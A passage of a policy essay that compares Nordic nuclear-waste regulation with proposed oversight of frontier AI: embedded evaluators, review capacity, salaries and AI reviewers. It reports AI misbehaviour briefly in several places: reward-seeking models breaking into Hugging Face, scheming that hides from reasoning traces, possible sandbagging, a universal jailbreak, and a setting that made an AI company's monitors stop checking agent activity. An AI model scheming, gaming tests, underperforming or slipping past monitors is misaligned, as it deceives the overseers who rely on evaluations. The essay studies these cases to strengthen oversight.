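| A small core that combines the findings | The same people stayed for years | Partly. Companies can hire them away | Yes, with better pay |
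| The regulator's own assessments | The developer shared its data, and the physics was mostly settled | Partly. Evaluators can run tests but cannot calculate the overall risk | Yes, for tests and for checking assumptions |
| Continuous observation | SKB cooperated, and Posiva had to | Only where a developer consents | Yes, and it matters more than it did for repositories |
| Public research programmes | The subject outlasted a doctoral degree | Yes for methods, no for particular models | Yes, with broad topics |
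| Contracted experts with impartiality rules | Enough specialists worked outside the developers | Barely. Many have worked for a developer or may want to | Yes, with rules about future jobs as well as past ones |
| Formal questions | The developer could not proceed until it had answered | No. The EU can demand documents, but a release need not wait | Only in part, until the law makes releases wait |

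### Models that change every few months

KBS-3 kept the same basic design for forty years, so what SKI's staff learned in the 1990s was still useful when SKB applied in 2011. Developers replace AI models far sooner. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on 3 September 2026 and released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, 75 days later. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a proposal for supervising AI laboratories, argues that older forms of supervision all developed around slower technologies, whose risks people could describe in advance and mostly undo.

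This rules out some kinds of preparation. SKI spent four years on a practice assessment of an imaginary repository at Äspö. If an AI regulator spent as long on a practice assessment of one model, and the developer released a new model every four months, there would be twelve newer models by the time the assessment was finished. A doctoral student who studied the weaknesses of a single model would have the same problem.

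But reviewers' skills stay useful after a model is replaced, because the same problems recur. During training, OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, became more inclined to seek reward. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that this tendency seems to have persisted, since the OpenAI models that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 were largely trying to find out how their test was scored. A reviewer who had studied o3 would have known to look for this behavior.

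A regulator can therefore still build up its staff slowly if it trains them in methods and recurring problems. STUK began expanding its expertise in 2006, six years before Posiva applied, by listing the gaps in its knowledge and deciding which skills it needed in-house. An AI regulator could do the same, but would have to update the list much more often. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) recommends that regulators also forecast how the technology might change and build evaluation systems flexible enough to handle those changes.

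Short model lifetimes are a bigger problem for reviewing a model after the developer has finished it. A four-month review that began on release day would end as the next model came out. Some of the evidence may also be gone by then. Charnock and colleagues cite research by the evaluator Apollo Research on scheming, in which a model appears to follow instructions while secretly pursuing another goal. Signs of scheming can grow during training and then disappear from view, because the model stops writing down the relevant reasoning or learns to word it innocently. INSITE had a similar reason for watching SKB's fieldwork, since some of the borehole data could not be collected later.

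An AI regulator therefore has more need to observe development than the repository regulators did. Charnock and colleagues propose embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators work continuously inside a company, with access similar to its own risk staff's, and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. US nuclear plants already have something similar, with at least two resident inspectors at each.

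The first trials show what outsiders can miss. During a three-week pilot at Anthropic, METR found that changing a single setting made the company's system mislabel an AI agent's activity, so the company's monitors stopped checking that activity. METR described the flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR and the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two, but still could not question the model involved.

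An AI observer would have to work faster than INSITE, whose understanding of the sites was usually about six months behind SKB's. An observer that far behind an AI developer might be describing a model the company had already replaced. Permanent observers may also come to share the developer's assumptions. Charnock et al. suggest that the observers' colleagues who do not work at the company should periodically review the findings, much as SSM brought in experts who had not followed SKB's work.

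### A developer that can release first

Formal questions worked in Finland and Sweden because Posiva and SKB had to wait for the regulator. AI developers sometimes respond well without that pressure. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test of whether the model would help people evade biological screening. With OpenAI's separate filters switched off, an early version rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request in the test.

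AISI was less successful with an earlier model, GPT-5.5. In six hours, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a technique for getting around the model's safeguards. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). But AISI could not properly test the final version, and it had no power to keep the question open until OpenAI answered it, as SSM could have done with SKB.

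A formal review also needs a fixed version of the evidence. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's published hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) fell from 4.2 to 2 per cent within hours on launch day. OpenAI said it had corrected the figures to give its best estimate of how the available model performed. Corrections are welcome, but reviewers need to know which version they are judging and what has changed since the last one. STUK made Posiva describe even its smallest design changes for this reason.

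Several proposals would give a regulator more power to make developers wait. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests first requiring developers to notify the government before a large training run. Developers might later have to submit a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, and might eventually need approval. *Who Can Say No?* would start with contracts between laboratories and their supervisors, but concludes that these bind only those who agree to them and that lasting oversight needs licensing, compulsory reporting and penalties set by law.

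*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) favours oversight by private bodies. It argues that government agencies are unlikely to adopt new technology quickly enough to oversee AI, and that fixed pay scales and slow hiring keep experts away. The Swedish review suggests that a country can combine private expertise with government authority. Private contractors and academics supplied almost half of SSM's review capacity, while SSM kept the legal power to ask questions and withhold later approvals.

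One drawback of licensing is delay. STUK's operating licence review ran 31 months past its first deadline, and a similar delay would keep a useful AI model off the market until it was obsolete. A regulator could reduce this problem by approving a model in steps, as Sweden does for the repository: first for use inside the company, then for a limited group of customers and finally for everyone. It could leave some questions for later as long as the developer could still withdraw the model. Nobody can recall a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) once the developer has published them, so the regulator would have to settle the serious questions before publication.

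### Testing without settled physics

SSM could estimate how much copper the disputed reaction would consume because it knew how fast hydrogen moves through clay and rock. Reviewers of AI models have no comparable way to calculate how a model will behave in a situation nobody has tested, so they have to rely much more on experiments and on arguments about what the experiments show.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, tried this on a safety case that Google DeepMind published for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that a model with harmful goals would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and some awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm. It used tests to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities.

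The six reviewers, each working about one day a week for three months, thought the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini did poorly on those tasks. They thought the tests gave only weak support to the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use, partly because DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming.

The reviewers also questioned whether severe harm requires stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after bad code sent out over four million orders in 45 minutes. Both were accidents, and nobody was hiding anything. They show that a single change can cause enormous damage if ordinary checks fail, and better test scores would not have answered that point. But because they were accidents, they do not prove that a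 hostile model could do the same without anyone stopping it first.

SSM's consultants, by contrast, could reproduce SKB's doses but had to accept its assumptions about canister failure. An AI regulator's own assessments would probably be most useful for testing a company's assumptions. The regulator could not calculate a single risk figure to compare with a legal limit, as Sweden's reviewers could. Barrett and colleagues also argue that testing the product is not enough without evidence about how the company works. STUK took a similar view when it examined Posiva's management and suppliers.

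The reviewers could not tell whether Google had used the safety case to decide anything, and they had to write their own definition of "severe harm". With closer contact, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing analysis. SSM had that option in its initial phase, before it commissioned detailed work.

Even so, the exercise took only about four person-months, and some of the six had never worked on a safety case before. A regulator could train new staff in the same way on other published cases, using a small fraction of the resources SKI spent on SITE-94. This training could also help standardise reviews. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) found no standard guidelines for deciding how much confidence a case deserves, and recommended that people from outside the developer look for weaknesses in the case.

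### Trade secrets and outside critics

AI companies publish much less than SKB did, partly to keep information from competitors and attackers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that public information will become less adequate as models grow more capable, and proposes that outside auditors verify developers' claims using secret material under secure conditions.

Banks and nuclear plants have long let inspectors see confidential material, so confidentiality need not stop a regulator from doing its job. Charnock and colleagues suggest company-owned computers, supervised access and limits on what evaluators can take away. The developer could remove sensitive details from a report but not unfavourable findings, and the evaluator would say whether the removals affected the conclusions. They also mention exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before publication. A regulator should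 refuse these, because companies would be most likely to use them when the findings were bad.

Secrecy would do more harm to scrutiny by people outside the review. The researchers who started the copper dispute could buy copper and test it, read what SKB had written and take their objections to court. Outside researchers can test an AI model once it is on sale, but they usually cannot examine its training or the company's internal monitoring. An AI regulator would therefore have to search harder for critics and give some of them confidential access, as SSM did when it hired Szakálos to review SKB's evidence.

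Barrett and colleagues suggest that when a developer withholds evidence from the public version, it should at least disclose that the evidence exists and explain its role in the argument. Outsiders could then see which conclusions they still had to take on trust.

### Paying for reviewers and keeping them

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) compares base salaries for senior technical staff.

| Employer | Base salary (US dollars a year) |
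|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 52,000–109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 126,000–175,000 |
| METR | 200,000–340,000 |
| AI companies' European offices | 241,000–422,000, and over 724,000 in some roles |

Even without shares, which can be worth a great deal, the lowest salary in the companies' range is more than twice the highest at the AI Office. STUK and SSM also recruited from a small pool, but their specialists often stayed for decades, and a core group depends on people staying.

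Matching the highest company salaries would be difficult, but competing with METR would not cost much. If AISI paid 15 core staff the top of METR's range instead of the top of its own, the extra cost would be

$$15 \times (340{,}000 - 175{,}000) \approx \$2.5\ \text{million a year},$$

less than 3 per cent of its budget. Civil service pay rules are therefore probably a bigger obstacle than the money itself. Pay is not everything either. The framework for private governance, despite its doubts about government, accepts that the British and American AI institutes had by most accounts staffed themselves well.

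The money could come from the developers. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes funding oversight through taxes, and cites the fees American tobacco companies pay towards their own regulation. Finland's research fee was 0.08 per cent of each company's estimated waste costs. AI companies have no such liability, but the same percentage of Anthropic's revenue, at its third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year, would raise about $54 million, or 60 per cent of AISI's budget. The law would also have to let the regulator spend what it collected, which SKI could not do in the 1990s.

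Impartiality rules would need to change too. A rule like SSM's two-year limit on past work for a developer would exclude many of the best candidates, and it would not address reviewers who hoped to join a developer later. Some American bank examiners may not take paid work from a bank for a year after supervising it. Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period before evaluators join a developer's competitors, to protect trade secrets. The waiting period should also cover the developer under review, to protect the review's impartiality. Salaries would have to be high enough for people to accept this restriction.

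### AI systems as reviewers

If reviewers are scarce, AI systems might do some of their work. They are already good at safety research when a test can measure success. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents ten measurable faults to correct in other models, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods significantly reduced these faults.

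The ability to judge an argument is harder to measure. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked ten safety researchers to score research proposals written by an AI model. It then asked models to pick the better proposal in 92 pairs where a researcher was strongly confident and had scored one proposal much higher than the other. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time. Other researchers would have agreed an estimated 77 per cent of the time.

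Guessing would give 50 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{92}} \approx 5\ \text{percentage points},$$

so even Fable 5 did only slightly better than luck could explain. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. General progress in AI had evidently not carried over to this task. Showing the two proposals in the opposite order could also change a model's estimate of which was better by up to 25 percentage points.

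The human benchmark is weaker than it looks. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and a reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong doubted that either people or models had enough time and resources to form a considered opinion. Before Baig and colleagues selected the clearest cases, two researchers agreed 53 per cent of the time. Discussion alone did not increase agreement, but it rose to 68 per cent among judgements that researchers still held with strong confidence afterwards. A regulator should probably ask its experts how confident they are after discussion, and give less weight to the judgements they are less sure of.

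Choosing between research proposals is also a different task from reviewing a safety case, so the results cannot show how well a model would review one. For now, a regulator could use AI for work that people can check, such as repeating calculations, comparing two versions of a document or tracing a number back to its source. People should decide which problems are serious enough to stop a release. METR and Redwood Research had to use AI agents for much of their analysis at OpenAI because there was too much material for people to read, and the agents were often unreliable. A regulator would also be unwise to rely on a developer's model to review that developer, for the same reason that SSM did not let SKB's contractors review SR-Site.

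### Fifteen core staff, forty experts and a model every four months

Suppose that an AI regulator had a team about the size of SSM's core group and its contractors, and that one developer released a new model every four months. Assume that the core staff spend half their time on reviews, roughly the proportion at STUK in 2020, and that each outside expert contributes a fifth of a year, the average in STUK's 2013 review. The team then has

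$$15 \times 0.5 + 40 \times 0.2 = 15.5\ \text{person-years a year},$$

or about 62 person-months for each model. STUK's review of Posiva's construction application took 18 person-years from its own experts and seven from others, according to World Nuclear News' *Finnish regulator approves Posiva's waste repository plan*. The AI team would have more capacity per year than STUK had, but each model would get only about a fifth of the effort that Posiva's application did.

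Barrett and colleagues needed four person-months to review one argument for one round. If a complete safety case contains five such arguments, for example on cyberattacks, biological weapons, scheming, safeguards and security, the team might divide its time as follows. The first row is based on a published figure, and the others are guesses.

| Work on one model | Person-months |
|---|---|
| Two rounds of review for each of five arguments | 40 |
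| Running tests that the regulator has already built | 10 |
| Combining the findings and writing the verdict | 8 |
| Reserve for incidents and surprises | 4 |
| Total | 62 |

In this review, the developer would have to answer questions on every argument, and the core staff would have time to consider how the arguments fit together. But the team could not also build a major new test. AISI's hardest cyber range took five months to build, which is longer than the interval between models. Five people working on it full time for that long would use 25 person-months.

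The budget also does not include permanent observers. Two observers inside the company would take eight person-months per model, as much as both rounds on one argument. The team could free that time by doing only one round on arguments that had hardly changed since the previous model. It would first have to check how little they had changed, and the observers could help with that.

With four developers on the same schedule, each model would get about 15 person-months, enough for two rounds on one argument and little else. The regulator could fully review one developer's model every four months and sample the others, so each developer would face a full review every 16 months. Or it could hire four times as many people, if it could find them. Money would be less of a problem, because the original team would cost about €4 million a year at STUK's 2020 rate, and even with AI salaries the total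 would be small compared with the developers' revenue.

Time before release would be the tightest limit. SecureBio had access to GPT-6.2 Astra for 22 days before OpenAI released it. If all 15 core staff worked on nothing else for those 22 days, they could supply about 11 person-months, enough for a first round on two of the five arguments. That would leave no time for the developer to answer or for the team to do a second round. Most of the 62 person-months would go into reviewing a model that had already been released, unless the team started during training or the law required the developer to delay release.
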